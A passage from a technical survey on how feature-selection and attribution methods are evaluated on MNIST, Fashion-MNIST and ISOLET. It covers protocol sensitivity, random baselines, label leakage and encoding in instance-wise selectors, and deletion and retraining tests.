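Changing the training settings can shift scores by as much as many of the differences that papers present as progress. Yasuda and colleagues reran their comparison with the same number of passes and the same batch size for every method. On ISOLET, Sequential Attention rose from 0.920 to 0.931 and Sequential LASSO from 0.920 to 0.921, which turned a tie into a one-point lead for Sequential Attention. On Fashion-MNIST, Orthogonal Matching Pursuit fell from 0.829 to 0.722.

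The two studies in the table also differ on Fashion-MNIST. Sequential Attention scored 0.854 with 50 pixels in 2022 but 0.836 with 60 pixels in the 2025 rerun, even though accuracy with all features was higher in 2025. More pixels should not hurt a well-trained classifier. The data split, network width and training schedule all changed between the studies, and the published figures don't show which change caused the drop.

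A subset is sufficient only for classifiers that can use it. In the earlier example where the label is the product of two features, a decision tree given both features can always be right, while a linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations of values right. Lemhadri and colleagues therefore tested each subset with both a neural network and extremely randomised trees, a variant of the random forest. Liao and colleagues used five classifiers on five datasets, and their method came first in 22 of the 25 combinations. This is good evidence that its lead did not depend on one classifier, but the choice of classifier can still change the winner, as it did in the other three combinations.

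The Concrete Autoencoder's scores depend heavily on the whole protocol. *Fractal Autoencoders for Feature Selection* (Wu and Cheng, 2021) tested the method with extremely randomised trees, while Liao and colleagues used a random forest and trained the selector both with and without labels. The figures below are for k = 50.

| Test of the Concrete Autoencoder | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | ISOLET |
|---|---|---|---|
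| Yasuda and colleagues, neural network | 0.909 | 0.839 | 0.893 |
| Wu and Cheng, extremely randomised trees | 0.925 | 0.823 | 0.879 |
| Liao and colleagues, random forest, selector trained with labels | 0.908 | 0.806 | 0.771 |
| Liao and colleagues, random forest, selector trained without labels | 0.868 | 0.808 | 0.790 |

The ISOLET scores span 12 points. The classifier is only one of several differences. Another is that Liao and colleagues used an ISOLET file with 1,560 recordings instead of 7,797. Thirty speakers saying 26 letters twice would produce 1,560 recordings, so the file is probably one of the dataset's five speaker groups. After the split, it has 48 training examples per letter. Atashgahi and colleagues also used a 1,560-recording version, so their ISOLET figures are not comparable with those in the earlier table either.

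Feature selection methods that don't use labels aim to preserve the whole input, so researchers often score them on how well the selected features predict the others. Wu and Cheng fitted a linear regression from the selected features to the full set and reported its mean squared error as the reconstruction error, alongside classification accuracy. On ISOLET, the two measures ranked their method and the Concrete Autoencoder differently. The Concrete Autoencoder had the lower reconstruction error, 0.013 against 0.015, but Wu and Cheng's method had the higher accuracy, 89.0% against 87.9%.

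This can happen because reconstruction error counts every column, whether or not it helps to identify the letter. A column that predicts a speaker's pitch throughout the recording may help to reconstruct many other columns but do little to distinguish B from D. Accuracy is the better measure when the goal is to classify letters, and reconstruction error is better when the goal is to measure fewer quantities and estimate the rest.

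Lemhadri and colleagues, Wu and Cheng, and Cao and Zhang all split ISOLET at random, which puts almost every speaker in both the training and test sets. With 70% of the data used for training, about 70% of test recordings have a matching training recording of the same person saying the same letter.

A classifier can then succeed partly by matching a voice from the training set. This probably raises accuracy, and it could also favour columns that describe the speaker, which would be less useful for new speakers. None of these three papers gives results for both kinds of split, so they don't show how large the effect is. The official split avoids the problem if the validation speakers are also absent from the training set.

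The same concern applies to MNIST. Pad and colleagues divided all 70,000 images 70–10–20 instead of using the official split, which puts different writers in the training and test sets. Unless the new split keeps each writer's digits together, the same person's handwriting can appear in both sets.

If a researcher runs the selection method on the whole dataset and then sets aside a test set, the test labels have already influenced the choice of features. Retraining the classifier on the training set doesn't remove that influence.

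Suppose a dataset has 100 examples, labels decided by coin flips and 10,000 columns of random zeros and ones. No column can predict the label of a new example, but the column that agrees best with the labels will match about 69% of them by chance. A researcher who picks that column and then splits the data into training and test parts should expect about 69% accuracy on the test part, though the column's true accuracy on new examples is 50%.

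Selecting features before setting aside the test data does less harm as the number of examples grows. With 784 random columns and 70,000 examples, the best column would match about 50.6% of the labels, instead of the expected 50%. With 617 columns and 1,560 examples, it would match about 54%. Selecting too early is therefore a minor error on the full MNIST dataset but could decide a close comparison on the reduced ISOLET file. In both cases, selection, the choice of k and the tuning of the classifier should use only training and validation data.

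### Why random subsets belong in the comparison

To judge an accuracy of 0.839 with 50 of 784 Fashion-MNIST pixels, a benchmark needs to include a baseline of randomly chosen pixels. Liao and colleagues added this baseline, which they say earlier studies often neglected, and repeated it five times. The figures are for a random forest and k = 50, and the last column shows how much of the accuracy gap between random features and all features the best method closed.

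| Dataset | Random features | Best of seven methods | All features | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.842 | 0.954 | 0.969 | 88% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.828 | 0.854 | 0.876 | 54% |
| ISOLET | 0.835 | 0.901 | 0.931 | 69% |

On Fashion-MNIST, random pixels came within 5 points of the full image, so the selection methods had little room to improve on them. Three of the seven methods did worse than random pixels, including the Concrete Autoencoder at 0.806. On ISOLET, the Concrete Autoencoder scored 0.771, while random columns scored 0.835. Training it without labels did not reverse either result. Without the random baseline, these scores would have looked modestly good.

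Random pixels do well because images are redundant. When 50 pixels are scattered over a 28 by 28 image, the average pixel is only about two pixels from the nearest chosen one. Garments are large, and trousers differ from a coat largely in which broad areas of the image are dark, which a scattered sample can capture. Random columns do well on ISOLET for the same reason. Its measurements overlap, and a random set of 50 columns is likely to include several from each large group.

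A method can do worse than random by choosing good pixels that duplicate one another. The Fisher score, for example, rates each feature separately by how well it separates the classes. Neighbouring pixels get similar ratings, so the top 50 tend to form clusters. In Lemhadri and colleagues' experiments, the Fisher score reached only 0.671 on Fashion-MNIST, 16 points below the all-feature network. They included no random baseline, but random pixels would very likely have beaten the Fisher score, since they lost less than 5 points in the other study.

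Poor feature scoring can have the same effect. CancelOut, a method that learns one gate per input, reached 0.743 on MNIST, compared with 0.842 for random pixels. Liao and colleagues plotted its pixel scores and found high values along the edges of the image, where most pixels are blank.

MNIST needs a second baseline, because about 34 of 50 random pixels hardly ever change. Most of the random baseline's 84% accuracy probably comes from the other 16. Drawing all 50 at random from the pixels that vary would show how much of a method's lead comes from avoiding the border and how much from choosing well inside it. Both baselines need many draws, because accuracy can vary a lot between random subsets. On MNIST, the standard deviation was 3.8 points for random subsets and 0.3 for the best method.

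### Sufficient subsets are not unique

A high score in a fair version of this test shows that the subset is enough for a particular classifier to reach a particular accuracy, which is what someone deciding which 50 sensors to install wants to know. It does not show that every selected feature is needed. Replacing one of 50 well-chosen MNIST pixels with a corner pixel that never changes might lower the score by a fraction of a point, so a subset can contain several useless features and still score close to the top.

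A high score also doesn't mean the discarded features are irrelevant. Wu and Cheng adapted their method to choose three non-overlapping groups of 50 MNIST pixels. The three groups gave almost the same classification accuracy, but a benchmark that treated the first group as the ground truth would have given each of the other two a true positive rate of zero.

The results of Atashgahi and colleagues are consistent with this. They ranked MNIST pixels by the same measure in an ordinary network and in two kinds of sparse network, which lack many connections. The top 100 pixels from each ranking gave accuracies of 96.23%, 96.24% and 96.22%. Such close scores don't show whether the three rankings chose the same pixels or whether one ranking is more correct than another.

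Retraining also reveals little about any model other than the new one. The new classifier can use only the columns it receives, whereas a network trained on all 784 pixels may base its decisions on different ones. For instance, the model in the three-feature example ignored x1 and relied on its exact copy, x3.

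## Testing subsets chosen separately for each example

Retraining is a fair test of a global subset because every example keeps the same columns, so the new classifier can learn only from their values. Instance-wise selection can keep different pixels for each image, so the choice of pixels can itself reveal the digit, and a classifier can be accurate even when the kept values are uninformative. Researchers call this encoding or leakage. Several of the best-known instance-wise methods do it, and the checks proposed so far detect only some cases.

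### Training a selector and a predictor together

L2X (2018) and INVASE (2019) both pair a selector network with a predictor network. The selector receives all the features of an example and outputs a mask s, with a 1 for each feature to keep and a 0 for each one to hide. The predictor receives the masked example and outputs a probability for each class. Training adjusts both networks at once to maximise the average of

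log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ·R(s)

where m(x, s) is the example with the hidden features blanked out, q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label, R(s) grows with the number of kept features, and λ sets the price of keeping them. After training, users read the mask as a list of the features that matter for that example.

L2X fixes the number of features k in advance, so it needs no penalty on the number selected. It samples features from a concrete distribution, as the concrete autoencoder's selector units do. INVASE keeps or drops each feature by a separate random draw, so the number it keeps can vary between examples. It also has a third network, which receives all the features and serves as a baseline that makes training less noisy without changing the other two networks' objectives.

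This objective rewards accurate predictions and small masks, but it doesn't require the kept values to be informative. Since the selector receives the whole image, it can classify the digit and encode the answer in its choice of pixel, for example by keeping one particular pixel for every 3 and a different one for every 8. The predictor trains alongside the selector and learns which pixel stands for which digit.

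Such a code needs few bits. Identifying one of ten digits takes log2(10), about 3.3 bits, while the position of a single kept pixel can carry at most log2(784), about 9.6 bits. For ISOLET, identifying one of 26 letters takes 4.7 bits, and the position of one kept column can carry at most 9.3. The usable capacity may be lower. L2X, for example, hides a pixel by multiplying it by zero, so a kept pixel whose value is already zero looks the same as a hidden one. This leaves fewer usable positions, but a code for the digits needs only ten.

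*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that the objective favours this. The best solution keeps at most one feature per example if the features fully determine the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalises each kept feature. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ISOLET all have far more features than classes.

Encoding can also hide just part of the evidence. In the earlier example, the label equals b when a = 1 and c when a = 0. A selector can keep only b in the first case and only c in the second. The position of the kept feature shows which case applies, so the predictor is always right even though the mask never includes a. Jethani and colleagues call features like this control-flow features. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. When the level is abnormal, a heart scan is the informative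 test, while a normal level may point to a chest X-ray. A mask that shows only the scan omits the troponin result that made the scan relevant.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) generalised this result to any feature that affects the label only through the range its value falls in, such as above or below zero. Two networks trained together can hide that feature for every example in one range without losing accuracy. If half the examples fall in each range, the mask can omit a necessary feature half the time. INVASE came close to this in the paper's synthetic tests, keeping the feature in about 51% of cases.

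### What a separate evaluator found on MNIST

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, a third network that scores the selector's masks but never trains on them. It trains to maximise the average of

log q_eval(y | m(x, r))

where a fair coin flip decides whether each entry of the mask r is 1 or 0. The flips have nothing to do with the image, so the positions of the kept pixels carry no information about the digit. The network can improve only by learning how probable each digit is given the kept values. Random masks also accustom it to missing pixels, which a classifier trained on whole images has never met.

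If the predictor is much more accurate than EVAL-X on the same masks, it was probably inferring the label from the positions of the selected features. Training a fresh classifier on the selector's masks would not reveal this, because the new classifier could learn to do the same. The same objection applies to ROAR, the retraining test for attribution scores covered in the next section.

REAL-X, from the same paper, builds this idea into the selection method. Its predictor trains only on random masks, and its selector learns to choose features that work well with that predictor. The researchers also built BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimisation but trains the two networks jointly. For each method on MNIST, they kept the setting that gave the smallest masks with accuracy within 5% of the 97.8% reached with all pixels.

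| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel per image | 96.0% | 11.4% | 84.6 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 42.8 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 35.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 7.1 |

L2X correctly classified 96% of the test images from one pixel each. Under EVAL-X, the same pixels gave only 11.4% accuracy, which a model could match by answering "1" for every image, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are ones. L2X can encode the digit in its choice of a single pixel, and the rule for choosing settings made this more likely because it selects the smallest mask that keeps accuracy high.

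The 30-point gap between BASE-X and REAL-X under EVAL-X most likely comes from how their predictors are trained, which is the main difference between the two methods. BASE-X indicated some digits, such as 1 and 7, by keeping a few pixels or none.

INVASE's result is harder to interpret. It selected mostly the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation with so many features. A mask that hardly varies can't encode much information, so some of INVASE's 43-point drop may come from a weakness in the evaluator.

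One such weakness is that EVAL-X almost never trains on images with 50 or fewer pixels left, because coin flips keep 392 of the 784 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14. Its predictions for small masks are therefore extrapolations. Jethani and colleagues compared it with separate models trained on individual subsets and found similar scores, but no such comparison can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible MNIST masks. A benchmark could instead draw the number of pixels at random, from one to all of them, and then draw their positions. The masks would still be independent of the image, and the evaluator would train on small ones too. Scoring random masks of the same size as the selected ones would show how much accuracy is possible without a selection method.

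An evaluator trained on the true labels measures data relevance. To test an explanation of a particular model, the evaluator should instead be trained on that model's outputs, as Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) point out in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. Even then, its score doesn't establish model reliance, because the evaluator, like retraining, can't distinguish a feature that the model uses from an exact copy.

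### Leakage without a code

Training the evaluator on random masks prevents the selector from using an arbitrary code to signal the answer. But a selector with access to every feature can still leave out every value that doesn't point to the right answer.

Suppose an example consists of three fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1, and the label is whichever value came up more often. Any single coin matches the label 75% of the time. A selector with access to all three results can always keep a coin that matches. An evaluator trained on random masks learns that the label is probably the same as a single visible coin, so it predicts that value. Its accuracy is then 100% from one coin per example, although no coin chosen in advance could give more than 75%.

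Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, gave definitions that cover this case. Let S be the set of kept features. A selector has no label leakage if

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

and no feature leakage if the same holds with the hidden features in place of y. In the coin example, a kept coin showing 1 makes the label 1 with probability 0.75. Knowing that the selector chose that coin raises the probability to 1, so there is label leakage. Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a selector avoids both kinds exactly when its probability of choosing S depends only on the values of the features in S.

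In another of their examples, the features are two independent bits and the label is their sum. For (1, 1) the selector keeps the first bit, for (0, 1) and (1, 0) it keeps the second, and for (0, 0) it keeps neither. The predictor receives a different masked input in each case, so it can recover the label and both bits, even though the selector keeps only 0.75 features on average.

To test existing methods, the researchers used a problem small enough for them to calculate the best possible score without leakage. It has ten bits, which give 1,024 equally likely inputs, and the label is

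y = (x1·x2 + x3·x4 + x5·x6 + x7·x8 + x9·x10)²

If x1 is 0, x2 makes no difference, so choosing features separately for each input helps. Linear programming gave an approximation of the lowest squared error that a leak-free selector could reach at each average number of kept features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all had errors below that limit. TabNet, which selects features and predicts within one network, predicted perfectly from two features. Under the formula, no method that truly uses only two features can do this.

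This is strong evidence of leakage because beating the limit is impossible without it, and sampling luck can't explain the result, since every method trained on all 1,024 inputs. It also shows that REAL-X's separately trained predictor is not enough to prevent leakage. REAL-X's selector still has access to all ten bits when it chooses which ones to show, so it can favour the helpful values, as in the coin example.

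### Choosing features without access to the rest

Oosterhuis and colleagues' own method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), withholds the hidden features from the selector:

1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Decide whether to stop, using only the values revealed so far.
3. If not stopping, use those same values to choose what to reveal next. Once revealed, a feature stays in the mask.
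4. Repeat up to a fixed number of steps, then predict the label from the revealed values.

A feature that stays hidden doesn't influence any of the choices, so the mask can't carry information about it beyond what the revealed values give. A separate evaluator is therefore not needed to rule out encoding as a source of SUWR's accuracy.

The drawback is that the first choice can't depend on the image. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that if every combination of feature values can occur, no leak-free method with a budget of one feature can adapt its choice to the example. MNIST doesn't strictly meet this condition, since most combinations of pixel values never occur, but a one-pixel mask that changes with the digit is still a reason to suspect leakage.

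SUWR may also reveal a pixel only to choose which pixels to reveal next. That pixel remains in the mask even if it is useless for that image. A benchmark whose ground truth is the smallest sufficient set for each example would count the pixel as a false discovery, although a selector could not have determined that it was useless without access to the other pixels.

The researchers compared SUWR with REAL-X and with the Concrete Autoencoder, a global method. The methods chose single pixels on MNIST and 3-by-3 pixel patches on Fashion-MNIST.

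| Comparison | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| SUWR and the Concrete Autoencoder | SUWR was more accurate, but only marginally above 30 pixels | SUWR did better with six patches than the Concrete Autoencoder with ten |
| SUWR and REAL-X | SUWR was more accurate | SUWR was more accurate |
| REAL-X and the Concrete Autoencoder | REAL-X was less accurate | REAL-X was less accurate |

Choosing pixels for each image therefore helped even without leakage, and it helped more on clothing than on digits. SUWR correctly classified one image of trousers from two patches. It also correctly classified an image of a bag from four patches, three on the bag's edges and one in the empty space above it.

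REAL-X did worse than a single fixed subset, even though it showed leakage on the ten-bit problem. Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that leakage made it overfit and that the random masks used in training hurt its performance. Leakage doesn't guarantee high accuracy on new images, so a method with a low score may still leak.

Research on reducing measurement costs uses a similar restriction, as when a doctor chooses the next test based on the results of earlier ones. *Dynamic Feature Selection from Variable Feature Sets Using Features of Features* (Takahashi, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2025) tested such a method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For each image, the method chose pixels one at a time from a random 100, using only the pixel positions and the values already revealed. When it could reveal only a small number of pixels, it was more accurate than random choice. It favoured central pixels on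 MNIST and outer ones on Fashion-MNIST, which fits how differently the images in the two datasets fill the frame.

### Measuring encoding directly

Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding is close to that of label leakage. Let E_S be 1 if the selector keeps exactly the set S and 0 otherwise. The selector encodes if, for some set S that it produces, the label still depends on E_S once the values in S are known. A fixed mask can't encode because E_S never varies, so retraining is safe for global selection.

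The paper then examines how well existing tests detect encoding, using two standards. A weak detector never gives its best possible score to a selector that encodes. A strong detector ranks every selector that doesn't encode above every selector that does.

They proved that EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one. Their proof concerns the version that scores by average log-probability, and the coin example shows why that matters:

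| Kept coins | Encodes? | EVAL-X accuracy | EVAL-X log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | No | 100% | 0 |
| Always the first | No | 75% | −0.56 |
| The first if it matches the label, otherwise the second | Yes | 100% | −0.29 |

Keeping all three coins scores highest by log-probability, as a weak detector requires. But if only one coin can be kept, the selector that encodes scores higher than the one that doesn't. The encoding selector also ties with keeping all three coins on accuracy, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy under EVAL-X loses the weak guarantee too.

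Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α·φ

where φ measures how much E_S reveals about the label beyond the kept values (their average conditional mutual information) and α sets the size of the penalty. With α = 20, the value they used, the encoding selector in the coin example falls from −0.29 to about −9.1, while always keeping the first coin stays at −0.56. They proved that a large enough α ranks any selector that doesn't encode above any that does.

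In an experiment on photographs of cats and dogs, Puli and colleagues built each image from four patches, two with colours and two with animals. The colour of one patch determined which of the two animals set the label. They scored five ways of choosing patches:

| What the mask keeps | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deciding colour and the animal that counts | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
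| Always the same animal patch | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best supports the prediction from the whole image | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The animal that counts, without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

Higher is better in all three columns. ROAR gave two of the encoding masks the same score as the best mask, so it fails even the weak standard. EVAL-X ranked the same two above the fixed patch. Only STRIPE-X ranked the two non-encoding masks above all the others.

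REAL-X also encoded in this experiment. When it could keep only one patch, it left out the colour in every image and kept the animal that determined the label. Jethani and colleagues found that REAL-X always kept the control-flow feature in their synthetic tests, but there it could keep as many features as it needed. REAL-X's predictor can't read the control-flow feature's value from the mask, so dropping that feature lowers accuracy, and training favours keeping it when the budget allows. Under a tight budget, REAL-X can predict better by keeping the feature that the control-flow feature points to instead. Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage, but they cite neither Oosterhuis and colleagues nor Puli and colleagues, whose earlier results contradict this.

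STRIPE-X would be difficult to use on MNIST pixels. It has to estimate how likely the selector is to choose each mask, and Puli and colleagues note that errors in these estimates can penalise selectors that don't encode. They tested it on five features, on four patches and on the five masks that a language model chose most often. There are about 10^22 ways to keep ten of 784 pixels, so almost every image could have a different mask. Dividing each image into 16 blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and keeping two would leave only 120 possible masks, but it would test a coarser kind of selection.

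### Passing the evaluator with selected evidence

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, had already shown how to score well on EVAL-X without a useful explanation. They worked with film reviews that a classifier labelled positive or negative. From the training data, they calculated how much more often each word appears in one kind of review than in the other. For each new review, they used only the classifier's label and kept the words most strongly associated with it.

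Accuracy under EVAL-X was 83.7% with ten words per review and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on whole reviews. Hsia and colleagues treated a drop of more than 10% as the sign of encoding, so their masks passed with ten or more words. They also trained four copies of the evaluator and kept words that a majority of the copies linked to the desired label. The real evaluator was then right 84% of the time with a single word per review.

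In EVAL-X's defense, the kept words are evidence, since a word like "dreadful" does predict a negative review. This makes the case different from L2X's one-pixel code. But a mixed review contains evidence for both sides, and this method shows only the side the classifier has already chosen. The selection therefore gives more information about the label than the words alone do, which is encoding by Puli and colleagues' definition.

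The same trick should work on images. A researcher could list the pixel values that are unusually common in each digit, classify an image, and keep the ten pixels that best support the predicted digit. This would make a useful control in an MNIST benchmark. If it scores as well under EVAL-X as the methods being tested, their scores aren't evidence that they found anything better.

### Replacing hidden values with random ones

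Ellinson and colleagues' Hide&Seek, published at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, returns to joint training but changes what happens to the hidden features. The predictor receives

z_j = m_j·x_j + (1 − m_j)·x̂_j

where m_j is the mask value for feature j, between 0 and 1, and x̂_j is a value of the same feature drawn at random from the data. SAND mixes features with noise in a similar way, but its mixture is the same for every example. Because the replacements look like ordinary values, the predictor can't easily tell which features the selector hid. The method also raises the price of keeping features gradually during training, so that the networks learn to predict before they learn to economise.

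Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible in an idealised version, where the mask contains only zeros and ones and the replacements are drawn to fit the kept values. This stops the predictor from detecting blanks, but the selector can still choose favourable values, as the coin example shows. Suppose the selector keeps the first coin if it matches the label and otherwise keeps the second. The other two coins are replaced with fresh flips, which are ideal replacements because the coins are independent. The value the predictor receives for the first coin matches the label whenever the selector kept that coin (75% of cases) and in half of the remaining cases. The predictor can therefore reach 87.5% accuracy, while a leak-free choice of one coin allows only 75%.

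Their MNIST test used only 3s and 8s and compared five methods by each method's four highest-ranked patches. Only Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently marked the left-hand arcs, which an 8 has and a 3 lacks. This result is encouraging but relies on judging the images by eye. Every method's predictor reached at least 99.1% accuracy, including the one for LIME, whose patches missed the arcs, so accuracy could not be used to distinguish good masks from bad ones.

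### Interpreting the copula method's accuracy

In *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking*, Peng, Fang and Li (2023) tested a jointly trained selector and predictor on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ISOLET. The selector, ChoiceNet, scores the features, a sampling step keeps k of them, and the predictor, PredictNet, classifies the masked example. Earlier methods add independent random noise to each feature's score when sampling. Peng and colleagues use a Gaussian copula, a standard way of linking random variables, to correlate the noise, so that the choice of one feature can affect the choice of another. They aim to avoid keeping redundant features.

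On MNIST, they also ran the method without the copula:

| Pixels per image | With the copula | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.77% | 86.93% |
| 20 | 92.94% | 87.61% |
| 30 | 93.57% | 88.90% |
| 40 | 93.79% | 92.73% |

For Fashion-MNIST and ISOLET, they plotted accuracy for k from 10 to 40. Their method was more accurate than most of the others in the comparison, which included L2X and the Concrete Autoencoder. The ISOLET result comes from a random 75–25 split, so it also has the problem of shared speakers.

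An accuracy of 91.77% from ten pixels per image can't establish that the method finds the right ten, because PredictNet was trained together with ChoiceNet and could learn to identify the digit from a code in the masks. The positions of ten pixels can carry about 74 bits, far more than the 3.3 needed to specify the digit. L2X reached a higher accuracy, 96.0%, with one pixel per image, but that pixel was nearly worthless when evaluated with EVAL-X. Peng and colleagues report only accuracy on real data, so their results fit both useful selection and encoding.

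The copula adds 4.8 points at ten pixels, but the reason for this gain is equally unclear. The kept pixels may overlap less, or correlated noise may make the masks for each digit more consistent, which would make any code in them easier to read.

Two of the paper's figures are meant to support the method, but neither rules out encoding. The first shows that the copula's correlations differ by class, with 0s well separated from 1s. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the copula captures real relationships between features, but it also means that something that shapes the mask varies with the digit. The second shows that the 120 highest-scoring pixels in several images trace the shape of each digit. This makes the masks look like sensible explanations, but a mask shaped like an 8 would identify the digit even if all the kept values were erased.

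Three checks would make the results easier to interpret:

- **Score the masks with a separate evaluator.** It should train on random masks of 10 to 40 features, and the benchmark should report log-probability as well as accuracy. A large drop from PredictNet's accuracy would point to encoding, though a small drop would not exclude selected evidence of the kind that Hsia and colleagues used.
- **Swap the masks.** If PredictNet receives an image of a 3 through a mask made for an 8 and answers "8", the positions are probably driving its answer.
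- **Train a classifier on the masks alone, without pixel values.** Accuracy near chance would rule out a simple code. High accuracy would not prove encoding, because even SUWR's masks can differ between digits, since its later choices depend on the values already revealed.

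## Testing attribution scores by removing pixels

Attribution methods describe a trained model, so the most direct test changes the input and keeps the model fixed. If a method gives certain pixels high scores, overwriting them should quickly lower the model's confidence in its answer. This tests how much the model relies on those pixels. Other tests retrain the model after the change, so their scores mean something different.

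### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test works on one image at a time:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution score to the lowest.
2. Overwrite the top pixel with a fill value, such as black, and record the probability that the model still gives to its original answer.
3. Overwrite the next pixel as well, and continue down the ranking.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve. The area is small if the probability falls early, so lower is better.

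Suppose two methods rank the same three patches of an image differently. The probabilities below are invented.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Normalised area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Order B | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

The area for order A is (0.98/2 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.10/2) / 3 = 0.48. Both orders end at 0.10 because the same three patches are gone by then. Order A scores better because it starts with a patch the model depends on.

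Only the order of the scores matters here, so a method that overstates its top pixel's score tenfold gets the same curve. The Sensitivity-n metric also checks the sizes of the scores by removing random sets of n pixels and measuring how well the sum of each set's scores correlates with the change in the model's output.

Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, point out that restoring the top k pixels is the same as removing all the others. Reversing a full insertion curve therefore gives the deletion curve for removing the least important pixels first.

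Redundant patches affect the deletion and insertion tests differently. For example, a model might output 1 if either of two patches is present and ignore a third. Removing one useful patch leaves the output at 1, so even a perfect ranking gets a deletion area of 0.5. Restoring one useful patch returns the output to 1, which gives an insertion area of 0.83. The best possible area depends on the model and the image, so an area of 0.5 isn't good or bad in itself.

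Published areas also depend on how many pixels are removed and which model output is measured. Gevaert and colleagues removed at most 15% of the pixels, about 117 on MNIST, to keep the altered images close to real ones. They measured the model's raw class score (the logit) instead of its probability.

### The value that replaces a removed pixel

A network needs a value for every pixel, so removing a pixel means overwriting it. On MNIST the obvious fill is black, which is also the background colour, so blackening a background pixel changes nothing.

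A network may rely on the blank area on the left of a 3 to rule out an 8. Filling deleted pixels with black leaves this area unchanged, so if a method ranks those pixels first, its deletion curve starts flat and it scores worse than a method that ignores them.

Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, can have the same blind spot. It moves in a straight line from a baseline image b to the real image x and scores pixel i as

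(x_i − b_i) × (average gradient of the output with respect to pixel i along the line)

If the baseline is black, every black pixel scores zero. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) calls this baseline blindness. A deletion test that also replaces pixels with black can't detect this problem.

Gevaert and colleagues considered three other fills:

- **The dataset mean** barely changes a pixel that was already near the mean. On MNIST, one mean for the whole dataset is a dark grey, so "removing" a background pixel makes it brighter.
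- **Random values** destroy more information but add speckle that the network never met in training.
- **A blurred copy of the image** looks more natural but may preserve some of what the test is supposed to remove.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, scores from the constant fill and the random fill had a rank correlation of 0.85 for deletion. The correlation was only 0.54 for insertion, which starts from an image made entirely of fill.

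Unnatural inputs can also make an unimportant feature look essential. Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, illustrate this with two features and a classifier that is 100% accurate on real data. Setting one feature to zero moves the points into a region with no training data, where the classifier's boundary is largely arbitrary. Accuracy falls to 50%, even though the other feature predicts the class better.

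ISOLET has no counterpart to a black pixel. If a researcher standardises its columns to a mean of zero, a zero stands for the average over all speakers and letters, which is an ordinary measurement. Overwriting one slice of a vowel's spectrum but not its neighbours also produces a combination that would be rare in real speech. Blurring is not an option because the documentation doesn't give the column order. Drawing replacements from other recordings gives each column realistic values, though the combinations may still be unrealistic.

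### Turning one digit into another

An early MNIST test made use of the black background. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the paper that presented the attribution method DeepLIFT. They chose an original digit and a target, such as 8 and 3, and computed for each pixel

d_i = (score of pixel i for the original digit) − (score of pixel i for the target)

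They then erased up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, in order of d_i and only where d_i was positive. They measured the resulting change in the model's log-odds between the two digits. A good method should erase the left-hand arcs of the 8, leaving what looks like a real 3, which reduces the problem of unnatural inputs.

The test measures how much a model relies on the removed pixels to choose between two classes. It can only remove ink, so it can turn an 8 into a 3 but not a 3 into an 8, and it still gives a method no credit for finding blank pixels that matter. Even when the log-odds change a lot, the edited image may not look like the target class to a person, so examples of edited images should accompany the scores.

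### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to deal with unnatural inputs. If the new model trains on images with missing pixels, such images are no longer strange to it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a model and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Remove the highest-scoring share of pixels from each image, for example 50%.
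3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat for other shares and compare with random removal. Lower accuracy is better.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) notes that many popular methods did no better than random removal under ROAR. Later work has found several faults in the test, so this result may not mean that the methods are poor.

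The most basic problem is redundancy. In the earlier three-feature example, a correct attribution gives all the credit to x3. When ROAR removes x3, the retrained model learns to use its copy, x1, and accuracy stays at 100%, so the correct attribution gets the worst possible score. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison for this reason. ROAR measures how informative the features are in the data, while the methods they tested aim to explain a particular model.

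### Information in the shape of the mask

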